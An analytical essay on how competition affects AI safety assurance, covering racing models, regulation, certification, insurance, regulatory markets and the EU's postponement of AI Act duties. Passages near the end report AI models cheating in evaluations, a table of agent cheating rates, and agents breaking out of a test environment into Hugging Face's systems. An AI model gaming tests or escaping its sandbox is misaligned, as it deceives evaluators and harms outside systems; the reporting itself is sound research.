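States usually take more risks in more decisive races, because a small shortcut raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is dangerous for the two states to know each other's capabilities. Both relax if they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners if they discover that they are close. In one simulation, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, was above about 6, and safer when it was below.

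In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness might have prevented the rush. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 made the Americans speed up, because it showed them that they were close behind in space. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. The missile case also shows haste and expense more clearly than neglected safety.

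The losing state's carelessness can matter too. If both states run dangerous tests, each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. When the states know nothing about their capabilities and *e* (their enmity, as in the earlier model) is 0.9, they choose only 55 per cent as much safety if it depends equally on both of them as they would if it depended on the winner alone, unless complete safety was already worthwhile. A race in which both states run dangerous tests seems closer to AI than one with a single risky launch, because developers in several countries test and release powerful models every year.

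These results matter for proposals to publish test results, such as the repository planned in the Paris Call, because publishing what a model can do also tells competitors how close they are. But in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot respond if the other holds back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In their model, openness about capabilities makes restraint easier.

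In a model of two competing firms, both risk a disaster that would end their profits whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Suppose the firms are equally advanced, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both develop at full speed, and safety research advances half as fast as they do. If both slow down to match safety research, their profits grow by only 5 per cent a year, but they avoid the risk. They are better off slowing down together if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year.

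They might still fail to do so. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, only pacing can sustain itself. In between, either can, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a large lead inside its laboratory before its competitor can respond.

Better monitoring does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop racing but never restart. If they see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by a predictable point. If they learn of them too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. But when the firms only partly trust each other, somewhat faster monitoring can make matters worse, because each prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Only very fast monitoring solves this problem.

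Knowing how capable a rival is can intensify a close race, but it can be safe for a developer to slow down if it knows its rival has done so. An assessor could sometimes show that a developer has slowed down without revealing how capable its system is, for instance by confirming that the developer completed an agreed test before release but keeping the scores confidential.

### When regulation helps

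If competition pushes developers to skip assurance, a regulator could require it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when this would leave developers better off. It simulates a population of developers who copy whoever earns the most. Safe developers pay for precautions and work at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and work at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out their earnings.

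In a short race for a huge prize, unsafe developers as a group earn the prize *s* times as fast as safe ones would, but lose it with probability *p*. They would all do better by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. If *s* is 1.5, *p* must be above 33 per cent.

The incentives are different for an individual developer. Suppose it is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. If it is safe, it splits the prize with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it takes the whole prize from a safe rival and splits it with an unsafe one. An unsafe developer therefore earns three times as much on average, and earns it *s* times as fast. Safe development spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, where *p* is the risk. At a speed of 1.5, the risk must be above 78 per cent.

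Below 33 per cent, regulation reduces developers' total earnings. Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers skip precautions that would benefit them all, and regulation helps. Above 78 per cent, they take precautions even without regulation. The two-developer game has the same three zones. With C at 2 and T at 1, both developers are better off skipping assurance if H is below 1, face a dilemma if H is between 1 and 3, and assure if H is above 3.

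These thresholds would be alarming as policy advice, since Han and colleagues consider unsafe development best at a 30 per cent chance of disaster. They reach this result because they measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings. They checked that the results still hold when developers share the harm, but they leave out patients and other bystanders. Including them would make regulation worthwhile at a much lower risk.

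If the race to the prize is very long, developers depend mainly on what they earn along the way, and safe ones do well. Regulators might then even want to encourage more risk-taking.

A regulator seldom knows how risky a new technology is until many people use it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore suggests letting developers choose whether to commit to safety and penalising only those who break their commitment. A careful developer can make its caution depend on a competitor's commitment, so a competitor that refuses to commit cannot take advantage of it. In the simulations, this led more developers to act safely in the dilemma zone than penalties alone did, and left developers free to take risks where the risks were low.

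The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call are also voluntary, but they lack the penalties on which this result depends. Penalties only work if somebody notices when a developer breaks its promise. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private assessors who can invest in good detection methods or save the money, and compares two ways for a government to pay these assessors.

If assessors are paid only when they catch an unsafe developer, good assessors earn nothing, because developers behave well when they face one. Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying assessors unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have detected. The government then needs enough expertise of its own to find out what the assessors missed, and few governments have that expertise.

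### How firms differ from states

Many of these models use the same mathematics for companies and countries, but the two differ in who pays for assurance, who bears the harm and who can change the rules.

| | Competing firms | Competing states |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for assurance | The developer, and its customers if it can raise prices | Taxpayers, and the armed forces if they have to wait for a system |
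| Who bears the harm | Customers, bystanders and other firms; the developer only up to what it owns | The state's own people, and often people elsewhere |
| Who can change the rules | A government with authority over all of them | Only the states themselves, by agreement |

A government can end the two-developer dilemma with a small fine. A developer gains only 1 by skipping assurance, so a fine of 1.5 for skipping would make both developers pay for assurance. The government would then never have to collect the fine.

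But suppose B is in another country and the fine applies only to A. A now pays for assurance and earns 0, while B skips it and earns 4. A's government has prevented half of the harm but put its own company at a disadvantage. A government may therefore hesitate to act alone even when it would gladly join a common rule. A large importing country can instead apply its rule to everyone who sells there, as the EU's AI Act does.

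No higher authority can fine a state, but governments have a stronger reason than firms to avoid disasters, because they cannot escape harm to their own populations by going bankrupt. However, they may also fear losing much more than sales. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that can either pause completely or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The model includes how badly the loser would fare, because a state that expects a rival to dominate it has more reason to race than one that expects only to earn less.

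Hostility particularly affects states that are behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a lagging state will not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivalry is only moderate or the state is not very capable. So two moderately hostile states could avoid the worst shortcuts without an agreement, though the finding offers little reassurance about bitter rivals.

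Racing a less cautious rival can also make a state less cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy. The effect would be the same for any state that believed its rival cared less about accidents, whatever their types of government.

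### Whether the assumptions hold

Most racing models assume that safety takes time or money away from development. Some of it clearly does, since a developer that waits for outside experts to test a finished AI model releases it later. But an auditor can review how a company handles complaints while its engineers train the next model, and a fault that testers find before release may save an expensive withdrawal. In the two-developer game, both developers would pay for assurance even without a fine if it cost less than 1. If assurance costing 2 prevented repairs worth 1.5, its net cost would be 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which spending on safety and spending on research reinforce each other. The assumption that safety takes resources from development is therefore most realistic for long tests before release and least realistic for audits of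 management.

Being first may also be less of an advantage than it is in the models. Later companies can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the law is clearer. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages often outweigh those of being first, and describe their analysis as a pessimistic scenario.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) argues that competition can distort the timing of releases in either direction. Companies release too early if the first to release gains a large advantage, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. They may also release too late, because each would rather let a competitor discover the dangers. Competition could therefore reduce spending on assurance even when companies are not rushing, if they rely on a rival's customers to reveal dangers instead of paying for tests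 themselves.

The assumption that developers share the harm is just as important. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, the developers may face no dilemma. If H is only 0.5, for example, they earn 3 each when both pay for assurance and 4 each when both skip it, so neither would want a common rule. The public would need protection from the developers' shared preference for skipping assurance, much as a town needs protection from upstream factories whose owners are all content to pollute.

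Developers' public statements are some evidence that they see a shared danger. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. That September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most capable models, and the heads of other American developers supported the idea. Bueno de Mesquita argues that such calls can be self-interested, since common rules relieve the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety. Critics reply that rules may mainly protect established companies from new competitors. Developers can have both motives at once, and public statements are too easy to make to be a reliable way of telling them apart.

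### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the United States and China are not in a race at all. The race to the Moon ended when somebody landed there, but AI has no such endpoint. A military lead would be permanent only if the leader used it to conquer or disable its rival. Knowledge also leaks so quickly that the leader's progress helps its competitors advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and China's DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. In business, an early lead does not lock users in, because they can easily switch between models.

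This objection is strong against models with one prize and one winner, such as Armstrong and colleagues' model, but weaker against the claim that competition creates pressure. Askell and colleagues note that companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which they still gain from speed, especially when the gap between them is small.

AI that improves itself could also turn a brief lead into a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and limits on chips and electricity. Whether this could happen is still the most important uncertainty in their argument, and Kaplan's proposal to track how much models speed up AI research would help resolve it.

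Open-ended competition can even favour assurance, because developers can respond to what their rivals did before. Suppose two developers play the game repeatedly, and each pays for assurance until the other skips it, after which neither ever pays again. A developer that skips earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It gains nothing by skipping if the chance of another round is at least one in three. If the other developer needs two rounds to notice, that chance has to be at least 58 per cent, so secret shortcuts make cooperation harder but not impossible.

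In the last round, however, nobody can retaliate, so both developers skip assurance. A developer or government that believes a decisive breakthrough is near may act as if it were in that round, even if the competition will continue for decades. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create one, because each side takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether going fast is good even for the competitor that does it. Two rivals who share that doubt could still cut their spending on assurance if each expects the other to rush for a decisive breakthrough.

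## When competition could increase spending on assurance

Competition leads developers to cut assurance only when cutting it pays. If hospitals paid more for triage tools with good evidence behind them, sellers might compete over who had the best evidence. Such a race to assurance rests on four premises:

1. Buyers value trustworthy systems enough to pay for evidence.
2. They can tell good assurance from bad.
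3. The reward exceeds what a developer loses by taking the time.
4. Rivals cannot cheaply imitate the evidence.

The fourth premise concerns rivals who copy the label without doing the testing. If a rival earns the same reward by testing its own system just as well, the first developer loses its advantage, but hospitals get two well-tested tools instead of one.

### Adding a reward to the game

In the two-developer game, A and B each earn 3 million euros if both pay for assurance and 1 million if both skip it. But each earns 1 million more by skipping, whatever the other does. Suppose buyers pay an extra 1.5 million to any developer that has assured its system.

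| | B assures | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A assures | A 4.5, B 4.5 | A 1.5, B 4 |
| A skips | A 4, B 1.5 | A 1, B 1 |

If B assures, A earns 4.5 by assuring and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 1.5 by assuring and 1 by skipping. Both developers therefore pay for assurance, even if they distrust each other and no regulator is watching. Any reward above 1 would have this effect.

The result is different if buyers pay the reward only when both developers assure their systems to common criteria. Hospitals might do this if they could not compare tools that had gone through different tests and so ignored both results.

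| | B assures | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A assures | A 4.5, B 4.5 | A 0, B 4 |
| A skips | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

There are now two stable outcomes. Either both developers assure or both skip assurance, and in each case neither gains by switching alone. A will assure only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so. The industry could go without assurance for years, although each developer would earn 3.5 million more if both assured.

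International agreement can help in both versions of the game. Where the reward depends on common criteria, agreeing on those criteria makes the reward possible, and a public starting date would give each developer a reason to expect the other to comply. Agreeing only on vocabulary or principles would not be enough, because hospitals still could not compare the results.

Where any assured developer can earn the reward, mutual recognition can raise it above what a developer gains by skipping assurance. Suppose buyers in each of three countries offer 0.5 million for a certificate their country accepts, and skipping assurance gains a developer 1 million. A certificate that only one country accepts earns too little to make up for that gain, but one that all three accept earns 1.5 million. Recognition could start a race to assurance even if no country's buyers paid more than before.

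### What buyers want and what they can see

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But this distrust doesn't necessarily make buyers willing to pay for assurance. A patient may distrust a triage tool, but the hospital chooses it and may care more about the price.

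Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024), in *Assuring growth*, saw a "burgeoning demand" for assurance technologies and argued that the United Kingdom could get a head start in selling them. But part of this demand comes from law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) noted that rules such as New York City's hiring law and the EU's AI Act had given companies a reason to buy assurance, and that governments were turning towards deregulation. If governments repeal these rules, some of this demand will disappear.

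Buyers can act on distrust without a law, as some did with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages people's email and calendars. It spread quickly in January 2026, and within days researchers found serious security flaws and more than 230 malicious add-ons in its official registry. According to Nguyen, some companies then banned it, which suggests a limit to how widely businesses will use systems without assurance. But the companies acted after the flaws became public, and avoiding a product with known flaws is easier than paying extra for one that somebody has checked for flaws.

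Even buyers who want good assurance may be unable to recognise it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" (American slang for bad used cars). Suppose half of all triage tools are good and half are poor. A hospital would pay 100,000 euros for a good tool and 40,000 for a poor one, but since it cannot tell them apart, it offers 70,000. If a good tool costs 80,000 to make, its maker loses money and leaves the market. Only poor tools remain, and the price falls to 40,000.

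A certificate that only good tools could get would solve this problem. If it cost 10,000 euros, the maker of a good tool could sell it for 100,000 and make a profit of 10,000. If poor tools could get the certificate too, hospitals would go back to offering 70,000 or less.

Investors have the same difficulty as hospitals. In a small 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27 per cent felt their firm had expertise on the subject, and 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

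Developers could publish more about their systems, but disclosing a weakness can put them at a disadvantage. It shows competitors, regulators and people who might sue them where the product fails. A competitor that publishes nothing avoids this risk. Buyers also have little reason to believe a flattering disclosure that nobody has verified.

Existing assurance schemes do little to help buyers compare products. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten AI governance instruments on whether they send a useful signal to the market. Six, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework, got the lowest rating. Three, including the EU's AI Act, got a partial rating, and only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme with a mark for consumers, got the highest. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and their paper argues for a new kind of certification.

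An honestly run test can also mislead a buyer if the model cheats. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a test or does something the rules forbid. It found that models sometimes cheated in evaluations where nobody had prompted them to. Another AI model searched the records for cheating and may have missed some cases, so cheating could be more common than AISI found. A buyer who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the model solved the task or cheated.

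### Delay and cheap imitation

The reward also has to cover the sales a developer loses while it tests. In the game, this loss is 1 million euros, which a reward of 1.5 million more than covers. If waiting cost 3 million in sales, the same reward would be too small.

Delay matters much more in some markets than in others. A three-week test makes little difference to a hospital that takes nine months to choose a supplier, but a frontier developer may lose a lot of business in that time if its customers can switch to a newer model in an afternoon. A race to assurance is therefore more likely among firms that sell to hospitals and banks than among the developers whose models those firms build on.

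Nguyen responds to concerns about cost by arguing that compliance is a one-off or periodic expense, while the damage from distrust keeps growing. This argument is more convincing for an aircraft design that stays in service for decades than for an AI model that changes four times a year.

Imitation assurance is a greater danger. Suppose a developer can buy a flattering report for 0.3 million euros instead of paying 2 million for real assurance, and buyers cannot tell the difference. The developer earns 4 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 5.2 million if its rival pays for real assurance, compared with 4.5 million if it does the same as its rival. Both developers would then buy the report and earn 2.2 million each, and buyers would pay 3 million for worthless evidence.

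Real assurance is the better choice only if somebody exposes at least 47 per cent of false reports before the buyers pay. A fine of 2 million for each exposed report would lower this threshold to 20 per cent. Even a race that depends on customers may therefore need a government to punish false claims.

### Where the reward could come from

Procurement is probably the quickest way to create a reward, because a large buyer can demand evidence without waiting for a new law. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to SOC 2, an American auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data. No law required it, but large companies began to demand SOC 2 reports from suppliers, and the requirement spread along supply chains until companies without a report struggled to sell to big customers. Nguyen wants the largest American companies to do the same for AI, with contracts that limit what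 agents may do and require tamper-proof logs of their actions.

But buyers can require a SOC 2 report because their competitors do, then file it without reading it. A hospital group buying the triage tool would do better to ask for the tool's miss rate on records from the group's own patients than for proof that an audit took place.

**Liability** rewards assurance when a court treats independent testing as evidence of reasonable care. A developer that tested its tool may then avoid damages that a careless rival has to pay. But liability can also discourage testing, because a developer that finds a fault and doesn't fix it may be worse off in court than one that never looked. Nguyen therefore proposes a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents, modelled on one that American aviation uses for near misses. An independent board would run it separately from the agencies that punish companies,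 and Congress would protect those who report. The protection would have to be narrow, because a company that could escape liability by reporting its mistakes would have less reason to prevent them.

Evidence that an AI tool is safer can directly reduce what its maker pays for insurance. Suppose an insurer expects a 4 per cent chance each year of a 10-million-euro claim from an untested triage tool, and a 1 per cent chance from a tested one. The expected claims are 400,000 and 100,000 euros a year, so the insurer could charge the tested tool's maker up to 300,000 euros less per year. The insurer also has a reason to read the evidence carefully, because it could lose money if the evidence is wrong.

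To set such a discount, insurers need to know how often AI systems fail, and Nguyen notes that no American federal system tracks AI failures across industries. Insurers also face the risk of many claims at once. If 500 hospitals use tools built on the same frontier model, a single fault in that model could produce 500 claims in a week. An insurer may respond by excluding AI from its policies instead of offering a discount for good evidence.

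**Certification** gives buyers a mark they can use without reading a technical report. If the mark is a simple pass, a developer that has met the minimum gains nothing by doing more, a problem Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe as a floor that becomes a ceiling. They suggest levels, as in LEED, an American rating system for green buildings. A building can earn one of four levels by collecting points in areas such as energy and water use, without being perfect in any of them. Levels would give a certified developer a reason to keep improving. An AI scheme would also need some requirements that must be met regardless of points, so that good documentation could not make up for a dangerous fault.

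Papakonstantinou and colleagues would reserve the higher levels for systems shown to benefit the people they serve. For the triage tool, that could mean evidence that urgent patients saw a doctor sooner. Such evidence is closer to what a hospital wants than a benchmark score is, but it takes longer to collect, and a new model may replace the old one before the results are in.

**Public comparison** lets buyers reward safer models without a certificate. On 1 December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from their developers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато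 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. An outside comparison therefore gives buyers information they lacked.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
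| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough for a buyer to act on. They also show that a developer's name is a poor guide, since Google's models range from 8 to almost 63 per cent. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such cheating warns of how a model will behave when more is at stake. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. In July, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

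Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This makes the scores harder to imitate, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. The comparison covers models, not the products firms build on them. It can help the triage firm choose a model, but a hospital still needs to know how often the finished tool misses urgent patients. Developers who compete on a published score also have a reason to improve whatever it measures and neglect the rest.

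### Who pays the assessor

All of these rewards make a good result more valuable, which also makes a lenient assessor more valuable. Credit rating agencies, which judge whether borrowers will repay their debts, show this risk. They began in the early 1900s because investors wanted the information, but from the 1970s the companies issuing the bonds increasingly paid for the ratings. Investors rewarded good ratings, as a race to assurance requires, but the agencies competed for the issuers' business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

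AI evaluation could develop the same problem. Nguyen reports that most of its funding comes from a small group of like-minded philanthropists and from the laboratories being evaluated, and proposes that Congress provide $50 million to $100 million a year for independent work. With public money, evaluators would depend less on developers but could come to depend on the government in power instead.

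### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a way to make assessors compete without letting developers decide what counts as safe. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license several private regulators and require every developer to hire one. Each regulator would choose its own methods. One might demand data from every car and use AI to spot dangerous driving, while another might inspect the developer's software. The regulators could also fine developers or order changes.

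Developers could switch between private regulators, so the regulators would compete on cost and convenience. At least in theory, they could not compete by being lenient, because the government would check the results and suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients' results were inadequate. For example, a regulator could lose its licence if the cars it regulated had too many accidents. The government would oversee perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

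Clark and Hadfield want to attract money and engineers to regulation. In 2017, Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. They imagine safety researchers leaving AI companies to found start-ups that sell regulation. Clark and Hadfield both had ties to OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and companies like it might prefer a private regulator they can choose to a public one. But the scheme differs from self-regulation, because developers would have to take part and would not set the goals.

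The proposal also suits countries that disagree about thresholds. Several governments could license the same private regulator, which would collect the evidence once and apply each country's own limit. Poorer countries could benefit from oversight that richer ones pay for, although every government might then wait for others to pay.

The scheme works less well for frontier models. Private regulators compete only if there are enough developers to support several of them. If only three companies build a certain kind of AI, each regulator may depend on a single client and have little freedom to be strict, because it can't afford to lose that client.

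How the government pays the private regulators matters too. In Bova and colleagues' model, a good regulator spends 1 unit more than a poor one and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a poor one never does. Companies can see which kind they face, and in the cases that matter most they behave safely only if it is a good one. The government can pay 1.2 units either as a "bounty" for catching an unsafe company or as "vigilant" pay, which a regulator has to return if it misses an unsafe company.

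| What a private regulator earns | Good regulator | Poor regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty pay | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant pay | 0.2 | 0 |

Under bounty pay, a good regulator has nobody to catch and loses the 1 unit it invested, so regulators stop investing and companies go back to being unsafe. Under vigilant pay, the good regulator keeps its 1.2 units and the poor one has to give them back. Bounties can also arise by accident if customers and journalists judge an auditor by how many scandals it uncovers, because an auditor that prevents scandals then gets no credit.

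Under vigilant pay, many regulators in the simulations invested in good methods when society needed them to, but not all did. If companies become so used to behaving safely that they do so whichever regulator oversees them, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 units and a high-quality one only 0.2. Regulators then cut their investment, and unsafe companies can return.

Paying regulators more also has a drawback. Suppose two companies compete and are unsafe whatever the regulator does. A good regulator keeps its pay only if it catches both, which happens 36 per cent of the time. If the pay is 1.2 units, investing would lose the regulator money, so it doesn't invest. If the pay rose above about 2.8 units, it would invest even though it deterred nobody. Bova and colleagues count this as overregulation when the risks are low, because it slows down companies whose speed benefits society more than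 their caution would.

In the model, the private market does better on average than a government that regulates companies directly and is equally good at detecting unsafe behaviour. The government makes every company behave safely where safety is worth the cost, which the private market fails to do, but it also slows companies down where the risk is worth taking. The private market's advantage matters less when much of the harm falls on outsiders, because overregulation is then a small concern.

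Vigilant pay needs an expert government, and it could also fail if a developer offered a regulator more for a favourable verdict than the government pays for an honest one. Bova and colleagues do not model such bribery, though they think a powerful company would find it harder to win over many private regulators than a single public one.

### Competition between countries over the rules

Countries can compete through their rules much as developers compete through their products. In *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’*, Smuha (2021) describes how China, the EU and the United States published national AI strategies between 2017 and 2019, all aiming for leadership. Smuha argues that this race for leadership leads to a second race over regulation. Good rules protect people, make clear to companies what is legal, and give customers a reason to trust AI. A country that finds the right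 balance could attract companies and lead its people to use AI sooner, and the first to do so may gain the most.

Smuha also warns that countries may compete by offering less protection. Both kinds of competition have appeared since. The EU passed the AI Act and then postponed its duties for high-risk systems. In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried and failed to impose a ten-year ban on AI policymaking by American states. In the game's terms, a government can attract developers by increasing the reward for assurance or by lowering its cost. Lowering the cost usually produces results before the next election.

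A large market can spread its rules even when other governments do nothing. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Suppose the triage firm sells 400 tools a year in the EU and 600 elsewhere, and meeting EU rules costs 500 euros per tool. Meeting them for the 600 tools sold elsewhere would add 300,000 euros a year. The firm will sell the European version everywhere if keeping a separate version for other countries would cost more than that, and will keep two versions if it would cost less.

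Developers can often vary software at little cost, for example by switching off a feature only for European users. Evidence spreads more easily than features. Once a developer has tested a model for the EU, it can show the results to a hospital in Kenya at almost no extra cost. But under the EU's code, developers send the main safety report to the AI Office and not to foreign buyers, so the hospital benefits only if the developer chooses to share it.

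Nguyen makes the strongest claim for competition between countries, arguing that trusted assurance gives a country market power. If American standards helped buyers in allied countries justify their purchases to boards, insurers and regulators, American companies would sell more, and each country that adopted the standards would make them more useful to the next. Nguyen thinks decisions by companies and governments over about three years will settle which standards win. The main precedent is aviation, where American airlines opposed reporting requirements but later benefited from their safety record. Aviation is a favourable comparison, though, because plane crashes are visible to everybody, while harm from AI, such as a biased credit decision or a patient waiting too long, may never be recorded.

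Countries can also fail to agree on a common standard because each hopes to own the winning one. Suppose two countries each gain 1 if they keep separate criteria. If they share criteria, the country that wrote them gains 3 and the other gains 2. Both are better off sharing either country's criteria than keeping separate ones, but each has a reason to hold out for its own. Until they agree, developers pay for two sets of tests, and buyers cannot compare the results.

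A government that hopes to export assurance services also has mixed motives. If British firms became the best at testing AI, the United Kingdom would gain whenever another country demanded more evidence, so it would have a reason to argue for stricter requirements abroad. But it would have less reason to help other countries train their own assessors, or to accept those assessors' results.

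## What competition has done to assurance so far

In theory, competition can either strengthen or weaken assurance. The evidence on which it has done so far is patchy. Laws are public and dated, but companies publish little about how much they test, and few people have measured what buyers would pay for better evidence.

### What would tell the two predictions apart

| Evidence | If competition reduces assurance | If competition increases it | What is public |
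|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | Assurance gets a shrinking share of budgets | It gets a growing share | Very little |
| Testing time | Developers test for less time before release | Testing time holds steady or grows, even when a rival is about to release | Almost nothing except leaks |
| Outside access | Fewer evaluators see less | More evaluators see more | Some, in developers' reports on new models |
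| Legal duties | Governments weaken or postpone them | Governments strengthen them | Nearly everything |
| Demand from buyers | Price and performance decide | Buyers pay more for better evidence | Small surveys and rough market estimates |

Even accurate figures on assurance spending and testing time could mislead. Suppose a developer spends 20 million euros on assurance out of a budget of 1 billion, and two years later spends 60 million out of 6 billion. Its assurance spending has tripled, but the share of its budget that goes to assurance has halved, from 2 to 1 per cent. Testing time is also ambiguous, because a developer that automates its tests may finish in a week what used to take a month.

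### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

Changes to legal duties are the best documented, and the biggest recent one was in the European Union. A regulation amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act's high-risk duties would have started.

| Rule | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
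| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |

The delay will last longer for some products than these dates suggest. A system already on sale when its date arrives is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. The original Act had a similar exemption, and the amendment makes clear that selling one unit in time covers every later unit of the same model. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without the new assessment, which gives the firm a reason to hurry the launch and then avoid major improvements. Only systems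 meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

The EU's official explanation, given in the regulation's recitals, is that standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which would have made compliance much more expensive than the EU had expected. The dates support the claim about standards. EN 18286, the quality management standard, gained legal effect two months after the duties should have begun, and the standards on accuracy and security were still missing.

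The standards bodies had already tried to work faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the plan to skip a second vote "exceptional and temporary". A committee that skipped it would leave comments from the public enquiry for the standard's next version. Europe was evidently prepared to accept less polished standards to get them sooner.

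The European Commission's first proposal also fits this explanation. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the duties for uses such as hiring would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. The duties for AI in products would have started twelve months after that confirmation, and by August 2028 at the latest.

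Other evidence points to fear for Europe's competitiveness. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025) describes the proposal as an attempt to reduce red tape, answer criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive. A Commission official told reporters that "simplification is not deregulation". But some of the changes were unrelated to late standards. According to Niestadt, the Commission expected its proposal to save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, including €222.75 million from relaxing a duty to make staff competent in AI.

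Parliament and the member states' governments then replaced the flexible start with fixed dates, the latest the proposal allowed. The duties will not start sooner even if every standard is ready by early 2027. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for these dates. That is only weak evidence that lobbying decided the matter, because the dates were already in the proposal and fixed dates help everyone plan.

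Late standards can't fully explain the delay, because companies can comply without them and the Commission could have written common specifications instead. But the EU has also postponed rules when there was no technology race. In 2023 it gave makers of medical devices several more years to meet new requirements, mainly because there were too few notified bodies to assess the devices in time. Late standards would probably have caused some delay anyway, and concern for competitiveness probably made it longer and led to other relief.

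The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not do a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, so there is no matching estimate of what the delay costs the public. The delay also hurt companies that had prepared on time. A firm that paid for an assessment before August 2026 gained little over a competitor that had waited, and both may wait next time.

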